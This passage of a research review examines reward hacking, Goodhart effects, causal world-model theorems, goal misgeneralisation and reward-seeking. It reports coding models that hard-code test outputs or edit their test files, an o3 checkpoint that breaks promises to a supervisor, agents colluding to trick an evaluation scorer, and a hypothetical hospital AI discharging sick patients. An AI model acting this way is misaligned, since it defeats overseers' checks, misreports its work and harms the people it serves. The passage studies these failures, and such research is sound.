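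Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches cases so unusual that the old relationship no longer holds. The spoon behind the head and the harm from extreme length in the worked example are both instances. Gao and colleagues also use length to illustrate it, since longer answers might really be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond it. Length can therefore lead to both causal and extremal Goodhart. Varying length independently of quality in the training data would deal with the causal problem, while the extremal one requires examples of very long answers or a limit on how far the policy can go.

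In adversarial Goodhart, an agent deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models. Agents that exploit the automatic checks on their work can come closer to this kind of manipulation.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that these problems tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial as optimisation gets stronger. A method that works well under light optimisation may have dealt with only the regressional problem.

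### Overoptimisation in language models

Tracking a chatbot's true reward throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

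They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves for the gold score were close to

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

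where α and β are constants fitted to each experiment (this β is not the KL penalty). The worked example has the first of these shapes. Its KL divergence is 0.25k², so d is 0.5k, and its true gain is d(1 − 0.32d). The peak comes at about the same KL divergence as choosing the best of 30 answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They attribute most of the downward term to extremal Goodhart. If the gold score and the proxy's noise were independent and normally distributed, the expected gold score would rise by a fixed fraction of every increase in the proxy score, so such noise could not explain a fall in the gold score.

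Larger proxy models and more comparisons both delayed or reduced the damage, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but it did not overoptimise more. There was weak evidence that proxy models with the same held-out loss were equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data. This is hard to reconcile with the robot experiments, where choosing a model by held-out accuracy could select the wrong one. One possible reason for the difference is that Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on answers from the same policy they later optimised, and used a gold model of the same general design as the proxies.

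In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the KL penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their setup also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want, because it treats the gold model as correct by definition.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

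*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this pattern. The definition starts with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a chatbot before reinforcement learning. A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

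In one example, a few self-driving cars in a traffic simulator can influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is higher when total commuting time is lower, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The cars trained on average speed blocked the on-ramps, which let traffic on the motorway move freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

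Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. But the proxy can still be inaccurate in situations the base policy never reaches, which is where hacking tends to happen. The requirement also doesn't specify causes, so it covers both a designer's formula and a learned reward.

Using the base policy as the threshold for reward hacking leaves out some training that lowers the true reward. In the worked example, where r is about 0.58, hacking by this definition starts at k = 6.25. Between k = 3.125 and k = 6.25, each further step of training lowers the true reward, but this doesn't count as hacking because the policy is still better than the base.

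The definition leads to a guarantee. Let G be the proxy gain in standard deviations of the proxy under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [G − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

with the true gain also in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the base, in the case of a robot by comparing the situations it reaches as well as its actions. It penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. An answer that has become 1,000 times as probable contributes 6.9 to the average that makes up the KL divergence, and 999 to the one for χ².

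Experiments in five environments compared the usual KL penalty on actions with a chi-squared penalty on situations and actions. In the traffic environment, training without a penalty lowered the true reward from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. The KL penalty raised it to −1,330 and the chi-squared penalty to −1,150, compared with −930 for training on the true reward itself. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the KL penalty left patients slightly worse off than under the base policy, while the chi-squared penalty left them clearly better off. Slightly smaller doses at each step can add up to dangerous glucose levels, so a penalty on individual actions can miss the problem.

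For the chatbot, the difference between the two penalties was small. The true reward, which again came from a larger reward model, was 16.37 for the base policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty. All the figures with a penalty are for the best penalty strength, and finding it required the true reward, which developers normally do not have.

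Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the idea further. They calculate the worst true reward function that is consistent with a given correlation and train the policy to do as well as possible against it. In standard deviations, the true gain in this worst case is

r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

A little algebra shows that this is positive exactly when the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is positive, namely when

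G² > (1 − r²) · χ²

In the worked example, the condition holds up to k ≈ 1.24, but the policy does not become worse than the base until k = 6.25. The gap arises because the condition assumes nothing about the true reward except its correlation with the proxy. Beyond 1.24, some other true reward with the same correlation would already have fallen below its starting level. To train safely for longer, a developer has to know more about the true reward, such as which features could matter.

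Both methods use a second network to estimate how far the policy has moved, and this estimate can fail too. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still entered situations that the base policy never reached, partly because that network had too little training. Tien and colleagues had tried a similar penalty on their robots, using a network they trained once and then kept fixed. The policies learned to exploit the penalty as well and did even worse. There is also no principled way yet to choose r when the true reward is unknown. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result.

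### When optimisation stays harmless

If the score equals the true reward or rises in proportion to it, more optimisation never lowers the average true reward. If the score is imperfect, the effect of more optimisation depends largely on how often its errors are very large.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, optimising the proxy has only a very weak Goodhart effect. But if very large errors are much more common than very large goal values, higher proxy values are correlated with lower goal values among the cases where the proxy is highest.

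Suppose the goal is normally distributed with variance 1, while the error exceeds any large number x with probability 1/x². The error will exceed 10 once in 100 cases, and the goal less than once in 10²³. Almost every case with a very high score will then have a very large error. Statisticians call distributions like the error's heavy-tailed.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is unrelated to the goal. If the two are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, then among cases whose proxy value exceeds a high threshold m, the average goal is close to

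m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This keeps growing with m whenever the goal varies more than the error. But the correlation between goal and proxy among the selected cases shrinks to zero, so the proxy becomes useless for ranking the best candidates, even though they are very good as a group. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign.

They also construct a case in which large heavy-tailed errors tend to occur when the goal is low. Selecting for a high proxy then drives the average goal down to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail of the error is lighter. Whether optimisation is safe therefore depends on which cases extreme errors affect, as well as how common they are. The same is true in the worked example, where the score is normally distributed but the true reward still collapses. Squared length makes the error depend on the goal in a way that the benign result does not cover.

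Heavy tails can also make a KL penalty ineffective. Earlier work that Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise found that, with a heavy-tailed reward, there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small KL penalty and low true reward. For example, under the error distribution above, the base policy gives answers whose errors exceed a million with probability 10⁻¹². If a trained policy gives such answers one time in a thousand, the average proxy reward rises by at least 1,000 or so, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.02 and 99.9% of answers are as before. The chi-squared divergence is about a million, so a penalty based on it would rule this policy out.

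Another approach, quantilisation, limits the optimisation directly. Demski and Garrabrant describe a system that ranks actions from a trusted source by their proxy value and picks at random from the top fraction f. If the proxy overestimates the source's actions by at most c on average, it overestimates the chosen action by at most c/f on average. With c = 0.05, the limit is 0.5 for the top tenth and 5 for the top hundredth. The limit holds whichever actions the proxy overestimates, but someone has to supply the trusted source and an estimate of c.

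Knowing when to stop is harder. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, so developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on how far they optimise. The worked example supports the first claim for anyone who sees only the proxy. Gao and colleagues predicted the later part of a curve from its earlier part, but they had the gold score to fit the curve to. Maier and colleagues also suggest that the worst form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. This claim is less certain because it depends on how errors are distributed in real systems, which Majka and El-Mhamdi list as still to be measured.

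Developers can look for the turning point during training by asking people to judge the policy's latest answers and checking whether higher-scoring answers are still better. They can also use these judgements to update the reward model. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that spreading the same total amount of optimisation over several rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score. But updating the reward model may not be enough. In their robot experiments, Tien and colleagues added comparisons from the latest policy and retrained the reward model 50 times, and the policy remained poor even though the reward model remained accurate on its test.

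## Does reliable behaviour under changed conditions require causal knowledge?

Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained on spurious correlations becomes unreliable when conditions change. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. In practice, though, models that use spurious features often do better in new conditions than models restricted to causal features, because many changes leave the correlations largely intact.

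### Why a robust agent must know causes

In an invented example, a doctor must decide whether to treat everyone on a ward for an infection, without testing anyone. Treatment adds 3 units of health for an infected patient and removes 1 for an uninfected one, so it is worthwhile if more than a quarter of the patients have the infection. In the hospital's records, 60% of patients had taken a vaccine. Of these, 10% had the infection, compared with 40% of the rest. Overall, 22% had the infection, so the doctor should not treat the ward.

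Now the vaccine runs out. If it prevents infection, 40% of new patients will be infected and the doctor should treat them. But if the vaccine did nothing, and cautious people were both more likely to take it and less likely to catch the infection, the rate will stay at 22% and the doctor should not treat. The old records would look the same in either case, so the doctor cannot tell from them which is true, however many there are.

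Regret is the utility an agent loses by not following the best policy:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

If 40% of patients have the infection, treatment gains 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 per patient on average, so a doctor who withholds it has a regret of 0.6.

Richens and Everitt represent the environment as a causal graph with a probability table for each variable given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on some of the variables. A shift changes a variable by applying a function to its value, for example by fixing it or reversing it. Shifts can also be mixtures, in which different changes happen with set probabilities. The agent knows which shift has happened but cannot retrain. The theorem makes two assumptions:

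- The decision affects utility directly, without changing anything else that affects it. Diagnosing a patient fits this assumption, but steering a robot does not.
- The best policy depends on the environment, so no single policy is best in all conditions.

If the agent has zero regret under every such shift, its choices are enough to identify the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect its utility, directly or indirectly. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments that have probability zero. If its regret is at most δ, its choices identify an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links and whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

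The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an observer knows the doctor's utility function but not the infection rate p among patients without the vaccine. The observer describes wards where a share q of patients have gone without the vaccine and the rest are certain to be uninfected, and the doctor cannot tell which patients are which. The average gain from treatment is

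q(4p − 1) − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1

so the best doctor starts treating at q = 1/(4p). If the switch comes at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.4. A similar set of questions reveals the 10% rate when everyone takes the vaccine. Since changing only the vaccine changes the infection rate, the vaccine must be a cause. In larger environments, the proof starts with the variables that affect utility directly and works back through their causes.

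If the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.05, the switch may come anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, and the observer's estimate of p will be between 38% and 42%.

### What the theorem leaves out

An agent without an approximate causal model must therefore do badly under at least one of the shifts, but that shift may never happen. For example, a doctor who is wrong about the vaccine will make no mistakes while supplies last. The theorem also requires robustness to changes in every variable in the environment, and Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to reveal less causal knowledge. It does not cover changes in how people select the data, although selection is one way spurious correlations arise.

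A LessWrong post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to detect changes through their senses rather than being told about them. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to a change is harder without being told about it. An agent that can do this could do just as well if told, by ignoring the message, so the theorem still applies to it.

The post also objects that the theorem concerns only behaviour. The observer chooses the variables and reconstructs the graph from the agent's choices, which does not show that the agent contains a separate component representing that graph. This is a fair objection to the phrase "world model". *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) does prove a result about an agent's internal state. If two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, a nearly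 optimal agent's memory must usually differ between them. Suppose the agent always reaches that point, discounts later rewards very little, and loses at most a tenth of the reward it would lose by taking the wrong action. Someone who could read its memory at that point could then tell the two environments apart at least about 90% of the time.

In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the theorem to agents, such as robots, whose actions change their environment.

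### Pursuing many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that stay in one environment but pursue many goals. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe them fully, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal can involve up to n steps in sequence. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is now a failure rate. The agent's choices then determine the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

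√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit falls from about 0.11 when n is 51 to about 0.01 when n is 5,001. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have learned an accurate model, even if it fails fairly often.

The proof uses goals that let the agent choose between two incompatible outcomes. For example, the agent can aim for an action to succeed at most k times in 100 attempts, or more than k times. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at around k = 70, the action probably succeeds about 70% of the time. No such method can estimate these probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only the immediate results of its next action, even if that agent is optimal.

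Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the recovered models still had a low average error. Later work has weakened the theorem's conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that act partly at random or cannot observe everything, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent is competent at only some goals, its policy may fit more than one model of the environment.

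An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals than to cope with new environments. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan without knowing which of two simultaneous features causes the other. Nayebi adds that even perfect knowledge of what each action does is generally not enough to answer counterfactual questions about what would have happened in the same case if the agent had acted differently. Wang and colleagues want reward models to meet a condition called counterfactual invariance, which depends on counterfactual comparisons like these.

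Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. If long answers are always better in training, a model can do well there without learning whether length itself makes them better.

### When spurious features help

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation, pools all the data and minimises the average loss:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

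where f(xᵢ) is the prediction for example i, yᵢ is the right answer and ℓ is the penalty for the difference. Any correlation that lowers this average is useful. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes a collapse in performance as inevitable once such shortcuts vanish, but this depends on how far the correlation changes and how much the model relies on it.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a simple demonstration in which an object's shape determines its label, while its colour agrees with the label in 98% of training cases. A model trained in the ordinary way was about 99% accurate on these cases but only 14% accurate when the correlation with colour was reversed. A model that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. The ordinary model would therefore be more accurate overall unless the correlation was reversed in more than about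 one case in six.

The same is true of the earlier least-squares example, where the reward model gives weight 0.5 to a noisy reading of quality and 0.4 to length. If only the correlation ρ between length and quality changes, the model's average squared error is 0.5 − 0.4ρ. The best model without length has an error of 0.26, so using length helps until ρ falls from 0.8 to about 0.59. At ρ = 0, the model with length has almost twice the error of the one without it. Training a policy against the reward model can push ρ that low.

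Researchers have tried to find the stable features automatically by comparing several training environments. The best-known method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features that let the same simple classifier work best in every environment. In Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, colour might agree with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. The best weight on colour differs between the two environments, so a model trained with IRM should learn to ignore colour.

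*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) tested this setup. When the role of colour changed, the worst-case risk was about 0.95 for ordinary training and 0.65 for IRM, which is still poor. IRM also needs environments that differ enough to expose the spurious feature. In simulations, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) found that both methods improved as the environments became more varied, and that IRM gained more on the group with the lowest accuracy.

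### The record on benchmarks

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for new environments, including IRM, on seven image datasets. The study trained 45,900 networks, holding back one environment at a time for testing. No method consistently beat ordinary training. With a larger network and randomly altered training images, ordinary training beat the best earlier published results on several datasets, including by 85.7% to 84.5% on one that contains photographs and sketches. Some earlier papers had not explained how training settings were chosen, so the researchers may have used the test data to choose them.

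Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested directly whether models that use only causes hold up better in new settings. For 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health and employment, they used existing research to pick out features that almost certainly affect the outcome. In every task, models that used all the available features were more accurate than models that used only causes, in both familiar and new settings. Using only causes did not reduce the drop in accuracy between familiar and new settings either. On the eight tasks with enough training environments to use IRM and similar methods, those methods generally did no better than standard models trained on the causal features.

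One task was to predict diabetes across racial groups. High blood pressure can be an effect of diabetes, so lowering it would not cure the disease, but it is still a useful sign of diabetes in a new group. It would be a bad target because a clinic rewarded for lowering its patients' predicted risk could prescribe blood-pressure tablets without treating their diabetes.

The causal models used only 4 of 25 features to predict diabetes and 5 of 7,491 to predict deaths in hospital. The theory guarantees the best worst-case performance only if a model has all the direct causes, so these models were not a fair test of it. But models with a broader selection, 17 features for diabetes and 1,445 for hospital deaths, also did worse than models that used all the features. Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory, but they conclude that its assumptions rarely hold in data like theirs. Their simulations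 suggest that causal features give the best accuracy only after a strong shift.

The benchmarks may also have been unsuitable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that, in all their datasets except Colored MNIST, a new environment changed the images but probably not how they related to the labels. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) discuss a pattern found on many popular benchmarks, called accuracy on the line, in which models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that this happens because the benchmarks do not include harmful changes in spurious correlations, and so cannot show whether a method protects against them.

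Averages can hide failures too. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies coherent groups of examples, within the new data in widely used benchmarks, where accuracy on the line does not hold: models that are more accurate on the original data are not reliably more accurate on these groups. Because the researchers were looking for such groups, their results show that the failures exist but not how often a user would encounter them.

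Newer methods have done better on tests built around spurious correlations. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports gains over ordinary training of 38.9% on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds and 49.5% on photographs of faces. Some older methods did worse than ordinary training. The new method uses a few unlabelled examples from the new environment, which developers may not have in advance. In a different setting, *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) found that supplying the correct causal graph made no direct difference when a model could observe its whole environment, but helped when it could observe only part of it or when the layout changed.

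### Causal knowledge and the intended goal

Richens and Everitt also proved the converse of their theorem, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy for any utility function that depends on the same variables. Such a model is therefore as useful for a bad goal as for a good one. In slides on the theorem, the research group Causal Incentives (2024) says one consequence is that robust agents can understand harm and manipulation. An agent could use that understanding to avoid manipulating people or to manipulate them more effectively.

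Suppose a second doctor knows exactly how the vaccine works but gets a bonus for every infection treated, so that treating an infected patient is worth 12 units to the doctor instead of 3. This doctor treats whenever more than 1 patient in 13 has the infection. On a ward where everyone has taken the vaccine and 10% have the infection, the doctor makes no mistake about causes but still treats everyone, which leaves the patients worse off by an average of 0.6 units each.

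An observer who did not know about the bonus could mistake the doctor's wrong goal for a wrong belief. Using the method described earlier, they would conclude that the doctor expected 32.5% of vaccinated patients to have the infection. Richens and colleagues' method also requires knowing the agent's goal, which it uses with the policy to recover a model of the world. Inverse reinforcement learning instead recovers the goal from the policy and a known world. The observer could discover the bonus by describing wards where the share of infected patients is known, and noticing that the doctor starts treating at about 8% instead of 25%.

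A chatbot can have low regret on the proxy reward but high regret on the true reward. If padding raises the reward model's score without helping the reader, a policy with a good causal model of its training may represent both facts. Better causal knowledge could then make the policy better at reward hacking, especially if it can reason about how its grader works. Unlike giving the policy more causal knowledge, removing the spurious feature from the reward model would change what the policy is trained to do.

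A model can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct throughout training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. For example, an AI system that manages a hospital might receive a reward for each patient who recovers. If patients in training are always discharged when they recover, and never before, the system could learn to pursue discharges instead. When beds run short, it might send sick patients home even though it accurately predicts that they will get worse. Its regret would be low if measured by discharges but high if measured by recoveries.

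## Is reward hacking always caused by a spurious correlation?

Reward hacking can occur without a spurious correlation. A policy can also learn a spurious correlation and fail without hacking its reward. *Beyond Reward Hacking* traces the problem to a reward model that learned the wrong thing from preference data. Other failures can look much the same from outside, but the error has a different source and a different intervention exposes it.

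| Failure | Where the error lies | Intervention that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| A learned reward favours a spurious feature | The reward model | Pad an answer, then compare the change in its score with the change in its quality |
| A check accepts wrong work | The rule that computes the reward | Run the accepted program on inputs that the check leaves out |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The goal that the policy learned | Separate the goal from whatever accompanied it in training |
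| Reward-seeking | The policy's reason for behaving well | Change what the model believes its grader rewards, and leave the task alone |

### A reward model that favours padding

When a reward model favours length, padding an answer really does cause a higher score, so a policy that pads has correctly learned what raises its reward. The error is in the reward model, which scores answers as though length made them better.

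Chen and colleagues call this mistake reward confusion. In one of their grid-world tasks, an agent must fetch a key. Most keys in the training data are yellow and most other objects are not, so a reward model can learn to reward picking up anything yellow. A method's performance on their tasks depended mostly on how often, in five runs, the reward model learned to reward the spurious feature. The error came from the data, so more comparisons with keys of other colours would help.

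### A check that accepts wrong work

Suppose a programmer writes a reward by hand for a coding model that must write a function to sort lists. The model gets the reward if the function gives the right output for three test lists. A function that merely stores those three outputs gets the full reward but cannot sort any other list. The check does exactly what the programmer wrote but covers very little of what sorting requires, so the flaw in the reward is not a spurious correlation learned from data.

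One could still describe this as a correlation that breaks down. Suppose 60% of the programs people write in good faith are correct, and all of these pass the tests along with 5% of the faulty ones. About 97% of passing programs are then correct, since 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.05) ≈ 0.97. Once a model has learned in training to store outputs, that share could fall to zero. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking would cover this case, since it requires only that the proxy and the true reward correlate under the base policy.

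But correct programs pass because they are correct, so the correlation between passing and correctness is not spurious in the way that the one between yellow and keys is. Storing the outputs is another way to pass. The programmer needs a check that covers more cases. Rebalancing a dataset would not help, since there is no dataset. Running the function on new lists would expose the problem at once, though real coding tasks need more careful experiments.

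The survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues sorts hacks into four levels, according to what the policy exploits. Only at the feature level does the policy exploit traits that correlate with high scores without causing success, such as padding and flattery. At the representation level, it skips the work but produces an acceptable result, for example by guessing an answer and inventing a derivation for it. At the evaluator level, it exploits a judge's weaknesses, and at the environment level, it tampers with tests, logs or tools. Wang and colleagues trace all four to the information lost when a reward compresses many aspects of quality into one number, which allows very different behaviours to get the same score. For example, if a mathematics problem is graded only on the final answer, a fabricated derivation gets the same score as a valid one that reaches the same answer.

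### The right reward and the wrong goal

In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only thing worth points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

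The reward was correct throughout. *CoinRun* (2023) points out that a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end are equal on every training level. A policy that is optimal for one is therefore optimal for the other on those levels, so the reward alone cannot determine which goal the agent learns.

Running right had also always taken the agent to the wall during training, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test which of the two it had learned. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The component that chose the agent's actions had apparently learned to move right, but the component that predicted future reward had learned a different correlate of the same goal. It gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible.

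Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, but small amounts of variation do not always work so well. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, moving the cheese around near that corner during training did not stop agents from using location as a guide unless the region it moved within was quite large.

Goal misgeneralisation differs from reward hacking in how well the policy scores on its training reward. Langosco and colleagues note that a policy with a misspecified reward scores highly while doing something unintended, whereas their agent scored poorly on the reward it was trained on. A developer who can still compute the training reward after a failure can therefore use it to tell the two apart.

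In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the policy must still be capable of the intended task. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained alongside a bot that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it lost capability and got stuck. When they instead replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it expertly and did far worse than if it had moved at random, even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting.

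Goal misgeneralisation does not require reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns in an expression and then evaluates it. When a user asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher replied "What's 6?"

The wrong goal doesn't have to be a spurious feature either. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Collecting keys does cause reward, but only until the agent has enough to open every chest. The agents had learned a real cause but not the point at which it stops mattering, much like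 the reward model that misjudged a spoon behind the patient's head.

### Aiming at the grader

A model may also learn that something grades its work, infer what the grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. By this definition, a simple game-playing program that collects points without finishing a race is not reward-seeking, because it has no concept of a grader.

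A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers made the grader's preferences conflict with the developers' intentions. They used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat some claim as true. The documents described what different parties prefer but never showed a model acting on those preferences. If the researchers had put the grader's preference in the prompt instead, the model might have disbelieved it, or recognised a test and chosen whatever it thought the testers wanted to see.

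In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference. This did not work, because a model that read about a European law requiring a certain coding style could conclude that OpenAI's leadership must want that style too. The researchers therefore gave two parties opposite preferences and trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of programs with mostly double quotation marks from the first and second copies, the measure of reward-seeking is

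ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂/(1 − p₂)]

which is positive when the model sides with the grader. The style choices had no right answer, so a difference between the copies could not come from one style being better.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. They used three style choices and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the invented European law. They finetuned 36 models per checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other parties, while choices among the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short programming problems but uncertain for some pairs of parties on longer ones.

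The researchers then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. To get access to a tool it needed, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. When the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion and OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's figures were 40% and 24%. The change in belief therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 for the late checkpoint and about 2 for the early one. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so the main effect was to make the model honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

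To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short problems, the measure identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because it had that tendency before the training. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to edit the files containing their tests. For one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points in the first model and 33 in the version without that training. In the second, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. Training with an incomplete check may therefore make a model more reward-seeking.

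The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. Differences between the documents could favour one party over another, but they cannot explain the rise between checkpoints, because every checkpoint used the same documents. The researchers also checked whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, and found that this did not adequately explain the rise. They had to revise the documents many times to get reliable results, so a finding of no reward-seeking in a new model would be hard to interpret.

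Models sometimes show the behaviour without special training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a late checkpoint that answered 4 when a user asked for an odd number, because a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. METR, an evaluation group, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They found that the agents had worked together for days to trick an evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

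Højmark and colleagues compare reward-seeking to the CoinRun agent's behaviour because both policies follow something that accompanied the intended goal in training. In CoinRun, moving the coin during training helps because an agent that keeps running right then loses reward. A similar remedy may not work for reward-seeking. The grader determines the reward in every training case, so a model that correctly predicts its grader never loses reward by acting on that prediction. Better grading would improve what the model does when it expects a grade, but might not change its goal.

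Reward-seeking is not always reward hacking. A model that seeks reward does good work when its grader is good, and it may correctly represent what causes its reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might instead pursue deployment regardless of reward. An experiment that changes only the model's beliefs about the grader could fail to detect that goal.

### The objection from misspecified rewards

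*One Bias After Another* argues that much earlier work attributes reward hacking to linear spurious correlations and neglects more complicated errors from misspecified rewards. A reward model represents an answer as a long list of numbers before scoring it. Researchers can sometimes find a single direction among those numbers that tracks a bias, and remove it. Removing such directions reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and answer position, but it did not solve sycophancy or a bias towards the writing styles of particular language models.

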